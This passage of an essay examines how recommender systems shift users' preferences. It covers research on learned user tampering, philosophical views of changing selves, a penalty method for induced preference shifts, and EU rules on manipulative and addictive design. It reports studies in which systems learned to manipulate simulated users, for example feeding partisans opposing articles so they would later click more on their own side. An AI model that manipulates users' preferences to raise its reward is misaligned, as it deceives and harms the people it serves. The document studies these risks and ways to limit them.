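A short-sighted system normally doesn't learn to make its users easier to predict, because changing them pays off only later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this still holds under a training method that runs several short-sighted learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Some learners happened to make their own later tasks easier, so they performed well and the method copied them. Short-sighted learners often behaved this way when trained with selection, but almost never without it. In a simulated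 news service, selection made predictions more accurate and also made users' interests drift faster and further.

They tried to prevent this by moving the learners between environments, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. That worked in their simplest tests but not in the news simulation. A company that keeps whichever model does best in a long live test runs a similar risk.

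Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied software designed to plan ahead. They simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and let the software recommend 30 political articles to each. The only effect on opinion they built in was that seeing an article from the other side made partisans more likely to click on articles from their own. The software learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which made them more likely to click on left-wing ones later. It learned similar strategies for everyone except the centrist.

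In both studies, the researchers decided how the simulated users would change, so neither is evidence that real people change this way. The studies do show that software can find and use such an effect if one exists, even if its developers never meant it to.

A short horizon has its own risks, and clickbait is the clearest. Suppose an honest headline is worth 2 to a reader each evening. A misleading one is worth 3 on the first evening, but she then stops trusting the site and gets nothing from it the next evening. A system that plans for one evening picks the misleading headline. A system that plans two evenings ahead each time it chooses starts with the honest one, because two honest headlines are worth 4 in total, while starting with the misleading one yields only 3. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

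Lengthening a recommender's planning horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. A system that plans over months will account for the long-term harm clickbait does to its objective, but it might also learn to form habits in users if that improves its results. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether real recommenders learn harmful strategies of this kind.

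Some influence yields more total reward than doing nothing only over medium-length planning horizons. In one example, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative.

| Steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
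| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the better plan only when the horizon is 6 to 15 steps. A company would introduce the problem by lengthening its horizon from 5 steps to 10, and remove it by lengthening the horizon from 10 to 20.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans, because this depends on the period over which the outcome is measured, whatever the engineers call the method. In 2016, YouTube picked one video at a time, but it chose each by the watch time it predicted for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a company repeatedly uses such a system and retrains it on the results, the system moves towards the best plan for the entire session, provided that its predictions are accurate enough. The same argument would apply to a feed that ranks each clip by the chance that it brings the viewer back the next day.

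### Earlier and later selves

Philosophers discussed this problem long before recommenders existed, because people also change their own preferences and each other's. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to describe adaptive preferences, in which people unintentionally adjust what they want to what they can get. If only the fox's new preference counted, nobody would have a reason to bring him grapes. The autoplay that never offered Ruth her Portuguese lesson could affect her in the same way. After a year she may not miss Portuguese, but it would be odd for the company to defend the autoplay on that basis.

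Elster's case suggests trusting the earlier self, and Derek's suggests the opposite. Parfit contrasted the view that a person should act on his present aims with the view that he should do whatever will be best for him in the long run. Under the first view, Derek might be right to become a poet, but under the second he would be wrong to if it would only make him unhappy. Parfit also doubted that anyone could evaluate a life from no particular time, because people always look at their lives from some moment within them.

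Krister Bykvist proposed that a person facing such a choice should consider the people he could become, and how each would evaluate the life he would then lead. This gives a sensible answer for Derek, since the poet would dislike his life. For Bob it counts in favour of conversion, since the converted Bob would be delighted. The proposal works for choices people make for themselves, but it assumes the later self is a trustworthy judge, which a company that produced that self can't take for granted.

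L. A. Paul doubts that a person facing a choice that will change who she is can make it rationally by weighing up what she values. If Paul is right, a company is in no better position to make that choice for her by calculating how satisfied she will be afterwards. Richard Pettigrew, by contrast, thinks a person can make such a choice rationally by taking a weighted average of what her different selves value.

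Whether the system should push Bob depends on how his natural and converted selves are weighted. If the natural Bob gets a weight of *w*, the converted Bob gets the rest, and each scores every step, then pushing is worth −100*w* + 100(1 − *w*) per step and doing nothing is worth 10*w* − 100(1 − *w*). Pushing scores higher whenever *w* is below about 0.65, so even equal weights would convert him. Diana has the same threshold, so anyone who wants to spare Bob and nudge Diana has to give their present selves different weights and justify the difference. Carroll and colleagues also worry that a person who sets new weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans. For example, Bob might give his earlier self hardly any weight after the first push.

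Cass Sunstein's simpler test for nudges is whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein defended a version in which the person judges after the nudge. The economist Robert Sugden objects that such a test assumes people have settled preferences for an adviser to consult. Experiments in behavioural economics suggest that people's preferences often depend on how and when someone asks about them. Ruth may approve of staying up late when asked at eleven at night but regret it at seven the next morning, and the test doesn't specify which answer to use.

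Pettigrew objects instead that a nudge can pass the test by manipulating the person into approving of it. He would require people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. Bob's conversion fails because he objects beforehand. Diana's nudge seems to fail too, but Pettigrew asks for her overall judgement at each time, which can give some weight to what she values at other times. When she is tired, Diana may not feel like exercising but still think that, all things considered, the trainer should make her.

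### Preferences about changing

If Diana thinks this, she has a preference about her own preferences. Ashton and Franklin, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, want recommenders to learn these meta-preferences because there is no other way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care how their preferences are changed. Diana might be happy for a trainer to encourage her but object to one that frightened her with stories about heart attacks.

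Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change the user, much as film classifications warn people before they watch. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them. If it concluded from someone's viewing that she liked musicals from the 1970s, she could confirm this or tell the system to treat those viewings as an exception. Both proposals require the company to foresee how an item will affect someone, which it often can't.

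This approach can explain the difference between Bob and Diana. Diana may dislike the nudge and still want to become someone who exercises, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. But each may be glad of the change afterwards, and a system could learn to produce that gladness too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might change people's preferences about their preferences, and so make its other changes look legitimate. A cautious company would then need to know whether users approved of that change, and so on without end. Frankfurt's account of the will faced a similar regress.

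The regress seems less serious in practice than in theory. A fast-food restaurant on the corner may change what somebody wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. Ashton and Franklin cite Pettigrew for the view that these higher preferences are more stable, though a serious illness or another upheaval can change them. The economist David George argues that most changes affect only first-order preferences. He adds that even if second-order preferences change too, they can still serve as a standard as long as they don't change together with the first-order ones.

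A company therefore needs some preference that its own system hasn't moved, not an endless series of approvals. The easiest to find is one that the user stated before she started using the system, but relying on it brings back the danger of lock-in. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food, then later tells it to forget all that and order a burger. Her first instruction is good evidence of what she wanted to want, but it shouldn't bind her for ever, any more than a gambler's lock should. If the assistant reminds her of it and she still wants the burger, it should let her have it.

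George's condition is also the most likely to fail with a chatbot that someone talks to every day. A feed of knife clips may change what Ruth watches without affecting what she thinks of her habits. A chatbot can discuss those habits with her, and a conversation that persuades her to stay up may also persuade her that there is nothing wrong with staying up.

### Judging how the change came about

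In these cases every judge is a version of the person, and the system may have shaped the version it consults, so some writers would assess the change by its causes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing how the change came about. If someone's answers change because she has thought about all the information, the system should use the new answers, but if she has stopped attending to part of it, the earlier ones may be better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that developers should look beyond what people prefer at one moment to the processes that form and revise their preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same shift in focus in other recent work.

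The main advantage of looking at causes is that an observer doesn't have to rely on the changed person's approval. We can ask whether Bob saw accurate information and opposing views, whether he knew what the system was for, and whether he could easily have stopped using it. The answers don't depend on how he feels about being a conspiracy theorist, and they can distinguish him from a man who comes to distrust his government after reading well-documented reports about it.

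It also matters why the system selected what it did. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. The first is often better, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet good arguments. Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a way to test, at least in a simulation, whether a system is acting on an incentive to change preferences. They compare what it recommends with what it would have learned to recommend if its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two differ, the system is using its ability to change those preferences.

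Diana's trainer would fail that check, as would most teachers, because they choose what to do partly for its effect on what people want. But Diana presumably signed up for a trainer. A reasonable standard would therefore let a system try to change someone only if she has asked for that kind of change. It would also allow other changes that are side effects of honest information and varied options.

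A good process can still lead to a bad result. Derek's assistant might tell him everything it knows about poets, and he might still become one and be miserable. People also acquire most of their tastes without deliberating. They pick up music from older brothers and food from wherever they live, so a standard that required careful reflection would count hardly any preferences as legitimate. Deciding what makes a process fair is also a moral choice, like choosing among the eight rules. It may be easier to agree on, since people with very different tastes can all object to being deceived.

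How users feel about the results still matters, but complaints should count for more than satisfaction. If a system has an incentive to produce satisfied users, their satisfaction is weak evidence that it has treated them well. A complaint is stronger evidence that it has treated them badly, because the complaint arose despite that incentive. Derek's unhappiness as a poet should worry his assistant's developers more than the converted Bob's happiness should reassure his feed's developers.

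If Ruth asks for knife clips tonight, the app should follow her current taste and show them, because the decision is hers. But that taste isn't evidence that the company was right to spend a year developing it. To judge that, we would need to know whether the app chose the clips because they made her come back more often, and whether it kept offering her other things.

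## Limits on steering in design and in law

A limit on steering can protect the options Ruth can reach, her choices among them, or the way her preferences form. It also has a drawback, usually less engagement for the company or more effort for Ruth. Preference formation is the hardest to protect, because a company that wants to leave Ruth's tastes alone has to know how its recommender would affect them.

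### Penalising preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate, before a company releases a new recommender, how it would shift users' preferences. The group included Stuart Russell, who has warned that an optimiser may make people more predictable, and its simulation measures that effect.

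The method represents a person's tastes at step *t* as a vector, *u_t*, and the item she picks as another vector, *x_t*. Her engagement with the item is their dot product, *u_t · x_t*. If both vectors have length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them, so a perfect match scores 1, an item at right angles to her tastes scores 0, and the worst match, which points the opposite way, scores −1.

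A company would estimate the effect of a new recommender in four steps:

1. It collects records of what its earlier recommenders showed people and what they picked.
2. It assumes a rule that connects tastes to choices. In the simulation, people choose partly at random but favour items that match their tastes.
3. It trains a model to infer a person's next tastes from her history. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so the model learns to infer tastes that, under the assumed rule, predict what she picked next.
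4. It takes a person's history, has the new recommender select more items, draws a simulated choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats. The average of many such runs shows where the recommender would probably take people's tastes.

The company then compares the estimated changes with "safe" ones, meaning changes that the researchers trust not to be especially harmful. They tried two versions. In one, the person's tastes stay as they were at the start. In the other, her tastes develop as they would if she had used a recommender that picked items at random, which Carroll and colleagues call a natural shift. The distance from a safe shift is

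*D = the sum over all steps of (u_t · x_t − u_t^safe · x_t)*

Suppose a feed turns Ruth's tastes by 80 degrees and then shows her clips that match them perfectly. Each clip is worth 1 by her present tastes but 0.17, the cosine of 80 degrees, by her original tastes. An engagement measure would record a perfect match, while this measure counts the difference of 0.83 per clip against the recommender.

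To train a recommender with the penalty, a company subtracts some multiple of each distance from engagement. After rescaling, this amounts to maximising

*u_t · x_t + ν₁ (u₀ · x_t) + ν₂ (u_t^random · x_t)*

where *u₀* stands for the person's initial tastes and *u_t^random* for the tastes she would have had with random items. The recommender has to find items that score well by all three sets of tastes. Carroll and colleagues gave them equal weight.

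The test used simulated users who adjust their tastes towards what they expect the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting all users towards those tastes. Some recommenders planned for the long term and others only for the next step.

| Recommender | Value by the tastes it induced | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
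|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

These figures come from "oracle training", in which the recommenders learned by interacting directly with simulated users and the researchers knew exactly how the users' tastes changed. Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items that had almost no value by the users' initial tastes. The penalty raised that value from −0.08 to 6.21 and reduced engagement by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

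The bottom row of the table also shows that, under the penalty, the items suited people's initial tastes (6.21) better than the tastes they had when they saw them (5.28). Someone whose interests had changed would keep getting items that suited her old ones. This is a mild form of the lock-in that can result from any rule that relies on initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that keeps tastes fixed, which is partly why they combine several measures.

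A real company wouldn't know how tastes change and would have to rely on the learned model. In the simulation, a recommender trained on that model did almost as well, scoring 5.61 by initial tastes. But the model overestimated the value of the recommender without a penalty, putting it at 1.28 by initial tastes when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked the recommenders in the right order, which suggests the method is better for identifying which of two recommenders shifts tastes more than for measuring how large the shift is.

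### Choosing the baseline

The penalty's weak point is the choice of what counts as safe. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare how people's tastes develop under a recommender with how they would develop if people could see everything and choose freely. Nobody can collect data on that situation, so the researchers use a random feed instead.

A random feed changes people too. In the simulation, it moved tastes in the opposite direction from the ordinary recommenders. On a real platform, it would show whatever people upload, and they upload what the platform has promoted. If half the clips are about football, a "natural" Ruth would see football half the time. The penalty would then leave some drift towards football unpenalised while discouraging a move towards pottery that she might have welcomed.

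The method also has the problem of revealed preference. If its rule assumes that Ruth watches what she likes, the penalty may protect a habit she would rather lose. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they use "preferences" to mean whatever drives behaviour at the moment, which may not reflect what a person wants in the long run.

No platform appears to have published a test of this penalty on real users. The researchers designed the simulation so that the long-term recommender would gain from changing people, so the results show that the penalty can work when that incentive exists, but not how often it exists. Some of what a real test would need is available. Netflix's partly random recommendations provide the varied records the model must learn from, and the experiment with social media feeds around the 2024 election shows that researchers can keep alternative rankings running for months.

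### Controls that users set

Asking Ruth what she wants from her feed avoids the need for a baseline. It protects her decision, and it costs her some attention.

In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a mock-up of a TikTok-style app to test how people respond to much finer controls than the usual on-off switches. Sliders let users set how much the feed relied on each of five kinds of data, including age and location, past searches, and what they clicked or lingered on. A coloured icon on each video showed which kind had contributed most to its recommendation. Another setting made the feed rely more on the past few days or on older habits, and a diary showed how particular actions had changed later recommendations. A user who turned down clicks and viewing time and turned up the subjects they had chosen to follow could see the icons change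 colour.

The 19 people who tried the mock-up said these features helped them interpret what the system was doing, and they wanted an active influence over it. That fits the experiment in which most participants set binding limits on their own screen time. But people who explore controls with a researcher beside them may never open the settings menu at home. Wu and colleagues also collected ideas for getting people to notice and adopt such features, which suggests they don't expect good controls to be enough on their own.

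Sliders also differ in what they let a user control. A slider for types of data controls which data the system uses, but not what the system does with it. Ruth could stop the app from using her location and still have a feed designed to keep her up until half past eleven. To change that, she would need to set the system's objective, for example so that nothing she watches after ten counts towards it.

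Choosing among ranking algorithms is easier than adjusting one. The social network Bluesky already lets its users pick feeds that other people have built. This protects users' options and reduces a company's power to steer them, since a user who dislikes one ranking can switch to another without leaving her friends. But relatively few people may switch, since only about a quarter of the participants in the experiment on X had left its default feed beforehand. Those who switch also keep following the accounts that the old ranking led them to.

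The timing of a choice may matter as much as the number of options. Ruth will probably choose different settings for her feed at breakfast than at eleven at night. An app could apply her breakfast settings in the evening and let her override them after whatever delay she had chosen in advance. This would treat her earlier decision as her own without making it permanent.

### Pauses and variety

A designer can put back the pause that autoplay removes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model of the impulsive and reflective viewer allows a rough calculation of what this would achieve. With very moreish content (*p* = 0.9), the viewer watches an average of nine items after she has lost interest. Suppose the app now pauses after every fifth item and the pause always gives her reflective side a chance to stop. She can then watch at most five unwanted items, and the average is no more than

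*0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ ≈ 3.7*

The net value of Ruth's visit rises from 1 to at least 6.3, minus any annoyance the pauses cause while she is still enjoying herself. That annoyance matters, since a viewer who wants ten items will see a pause or two without benefit. The calculation also assumes that pauses keep working, but after a month Ruth may tap "continue" as automatically as she swipes.

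Friction can also backfire, as the celebrity bedtime reminders did on the Chinese video platform. A pause with no content gives the recommender less to learn from.

An app could protect Ruth's options by reserving one of the ten places on her screen for something it hadn't picked by predicted response. This would stop it from hiding the Portuguese lesson altogether. Random choice alone would work slowly, because if the app picked one subject each evening from a list of fifty, languages would come up about seven times a year. It would do better to draw on things Ruth once watched or said she wanted to try. Variety doesn't necessarily reduce engagement. On YouTube, it increased the number of people who returned each day, which doesn't help someone who wants to watch less.

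### What European law already requires

Companies have little reason to adopt a limit that reduces engagement by 30 per cent, so whether they adopt one depends largely on the law. The European Union has gone further than most governments, and its rules protect different parts of the process.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Requirement | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | In force | Platforms explain how they rank | Decisions |
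| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | In force | The largest platforms offer a feed without profiling | Options |
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | No harmful manipulation by AI systems | Decisions |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | No deceptive or manipulative interfaces | Decisions |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | Users can switch off addictive features | Decisions |

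Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small firms, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must state which criteria matter most and why. A platform that offers several rankings must also let people switch between them at any time, from the part of the app that shows the results.

Ruth can learn from this that viewing time counts, but not what the system has predicted about her or why it showed her a particular advert tonight. She would need to know these things to decide whether to resist the advert.

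Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option for each of their recommender systems that doesn't use profiling. Profiling roughly means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about a person. A feed that showed everybody the day's most-watched clips would presumably qualify, even if those clips were as hard to stop watching as any others. Platforms can also leave the profiled feed as the default.

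In October 2025, an Amsterdam court considered how easy it must be to use a feed that isn't based on profiling. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. The court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed directly accessible and to keep it in place once a user had chosen it, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The ruling came in urgent proceedings and covered only users in the Netherlands. Meta said it would appeal.

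The court based its reasoning on the Digital Services Act's ban on interfaces that manipulate people or impair their ability to choose freely. That seems right, because if the app resets Ruth's choice every time she opens it, she has to make the same decision several times a day, and the company benefits whenever she forgets. Saving her choice takes little engineering, although it may cost the company a good deal of advertising revenue.

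Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and covers chatbots as well as feeds. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A parallel rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

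The ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, so it is easier to apply to software that has learned a harmful strategy without being told to. The word "purposefully" still leaves some room for argument. The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what an ordinary feed does. Offering Ruth a dating subscription when she is loneliest would probably not qualify. A betting company's chatbot that urged Daniel to gamble after he lost his job might, because his economic situation made him vulnerable and he could lose a great deal of money.

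### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a law aimed more directly at the design of apps. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which the Commission says was conceived before the attention economy and personalisation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force.

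Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that come under the older consumer and data protection rules. Article 10 would also cover traders that aren't platforms, such as a sleep-coaching company. An annex would list particular tricks that are banned in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it without new legislation.

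Consumer law forbids practices that distort a "transactional decision", which most people would take to mean a purchase. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out that the proposal would make clear that continuing to use a service also counts. An app that used a trick to keep Ruth scrolling could therefore break the law even if she spent no money.

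Article 17 deals with addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and a parallel one for children, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use that term in their operative provisions. The article recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), services would have to let people disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be foreseen to do so. The foreseeability test, like the AI Act's coverage of effects, would prevent a company from escaping the duty by saying that its software had learned the pattern from clicks. The largest fines would reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

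The proposal is weaker on timing and mood. Article 12 would restrict adverts that rely on profiling if they target minors or use especially sensitive personal data, such as data about health. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban that also covered personalised adverts exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 leaves this out. The dating advert aimed at lonely people would therefore have to fall under one of the broader rules.

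Those rules consider personal circumstances only if they are "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from circumstances and not only from categories such as age. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) goes further, arguing that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anybody responds to commercial pressure. Ruth may be easiest to influence on an evening when she is tired, which is hardly a grave circumstance.

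### Leaving the work to users

The consumer commissioner, Michael McGrath, promised "more choice and control for consumers" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). The head of the European Consumer Organisation welcomed the proposal as a way to give people back control over their time and money online (Kitson, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, 2026).

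Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that an off switch leaves people to protect themselves against features that companies design, test and profit from. She compares it to cookie banners. Companies made consent to tracking tedious to navigate, and people's frustration became an argument for weakening the law. She also worries that a company could cite its off switch as a defence when regulators accuse it of manipulation, and wants the text to rule this out.

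EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had asked for more. It called for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. It also wanted regulators to presume that a design is unfair if it removes the cues that help people stop, a description that fits autoplay well. The Commission had considered having such features off by default as early as 2025, along with letting people opt out of algorithmic recommendations, according to an account published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the impact assessment rejected a universal off-by-default rule, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

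She replies that 58 per cent of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted to opt in to such features. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who answer consultations are unusual and the figure leaves out everyone who opposed action. Even among supporters of action, the preference for opting in was far from unanimous, which matters if the case for the default rests on what people want.

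The ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, criticises the proposal, arguing that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It adds that books and television might also count as addictive if the test were "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

ITIF is right that "excessive" needs a standard, but a regulator who set one for everybody would be deciding how people should spend their free time. A law can avoid both the diagnosis and the imposed standard by applying to features that keep people using a service for longer than they intended. Researchers could measure this with a simple experiment, asking people how long they mean to stay and then randomly turning autoplay on or off. Novels might also fail this test, but they don't use data about each reader to predict when she is likely to stop, and they don't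 continue automatically.

### Whether off by default is paternalistic

If the law required companies to leave autoplay off until a user switched it on, whether the rule was paternalistic would depend partly on the reason for it. On Shiffrin's account, a lawmaker who wanted the rule because people like Ruth can't be trusted to stop would be acting paternalistically, even if users could reverse the setting. But another lawmaker could support the same rule without any view about how long Ruth should watch, because autoplay starts the next clip without a decision from Ruth and the rule would make the company get one first. This second lawmaker's position resembles that of Shiffrin's court, which refuses to enforce an unfair contract.

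The rule wouldn't override a choice Ruth had already made, either. Someone has to decide whether autoplay is on or off when she installs the app, and at present the company does. The app could avoid a default by asking her when she first opens it. This seems the best solution for one or two features, but forty such questions would create the same problem as cookie banners.

A reversible default lets Ruth make the final choice but changes who has to act. Suppose 60 of 100 users would rather not have autoplay, and only one user in ten ever changes a setting.

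| Default | Change the setting | Left with a setting they don't want |
|---|---|---|
| On | 6 switch it off | 54 who would prefer it off |
| Off | 4 switch it on | 36 who would prefer it on |

On these figures, the better default is the one most people want, so if only 40 preferred autoplay off, on would be the better default. But the two groups aren't equally likely to keep a setting they don't want. A user who misses autoplay notices at the end of every clip, and the company has a reason to tell her where the switch is. A user who would prefer it off gets no pause between clips to consider the setting, and the company has no reason to mention it. Off by default may therefore be easier to correct, and could leave fewer people with the wrong setting even if a small majority wanted autoplay.

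If the company asked Ruth every night whether she wanted autoplay back, it would be wearing her down, even if it meant to help. The proposed blacklist would prohibit this, since it includes repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. The same standard should apply to governments. A law that made Ruth confirm every evening that she still wanted autoplay would disregard her answer, much as Meta's apps disregarded the choice of an unprofiled feed.

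Conly would probably think a reversible default does too little, and a setting he can reverse with one tap would hardly stop a gambler like Daniel. That is a reason to offer people locks they can choose for themselves, but not to impose them on everybody who likes autoplay, since two hours of videos rarely do the kind of damage that a night's betting can.

### Changes too slow for the law to catch

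The existing and proposed rules work best on problems where somebody can point to a screen, a statement or a decision. A regulator can open an app to check whether it has an off switch, compare its screens with a list of banned designs, and test whether a setting survives a restart. With more effort, she can find out whether a chatbot's claims are false.

A specific wrong is much harder to identify when preferences change gradually. Ruth's feed may turn her into a knife enthusiast over a year even if every clip is honest and every switch works, and by the end she may want to watch everything she is shown. To apply the AI Act's ban, somebody would have to show that she made decisions she wouldn't otherwise have made, which means comparing her with a Ruth who never used the app. They would also have to show significant harm, and a new interest in knives isn't harm, although one of the Act's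 recitals allows for harm that builds up over time.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act may offer more. They require the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to physical and mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. A regulator could ask a platform to estimate in its assessment how each major new recommender would shift people's tastes, using something like Carroll and colleagues' method. The regulator, rather than the platform, should choose the baseline for this estimate.

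Going further and banning undesirable shifts as such would be a mistake, because an official would have to decide which tastes people ought to have. That would give the official the kind of power over people that makes the feeds worrying. A government could also use such a law to stop a platform from showing people things that turned them against the government.

Officials could require measurement without making that decision. For example, a platform might offer some of its new adult users a simple feed for their first year and randomly assign the volunteers to that feed or the usual one. It would then show both groups the same clips and ask them the same questions about how they want to spend their time. The platform would lose some engagement from a small share of its users. Like other experiments on individuals, this one would not detect tastes that people pick up from friends who use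 the usual feed.
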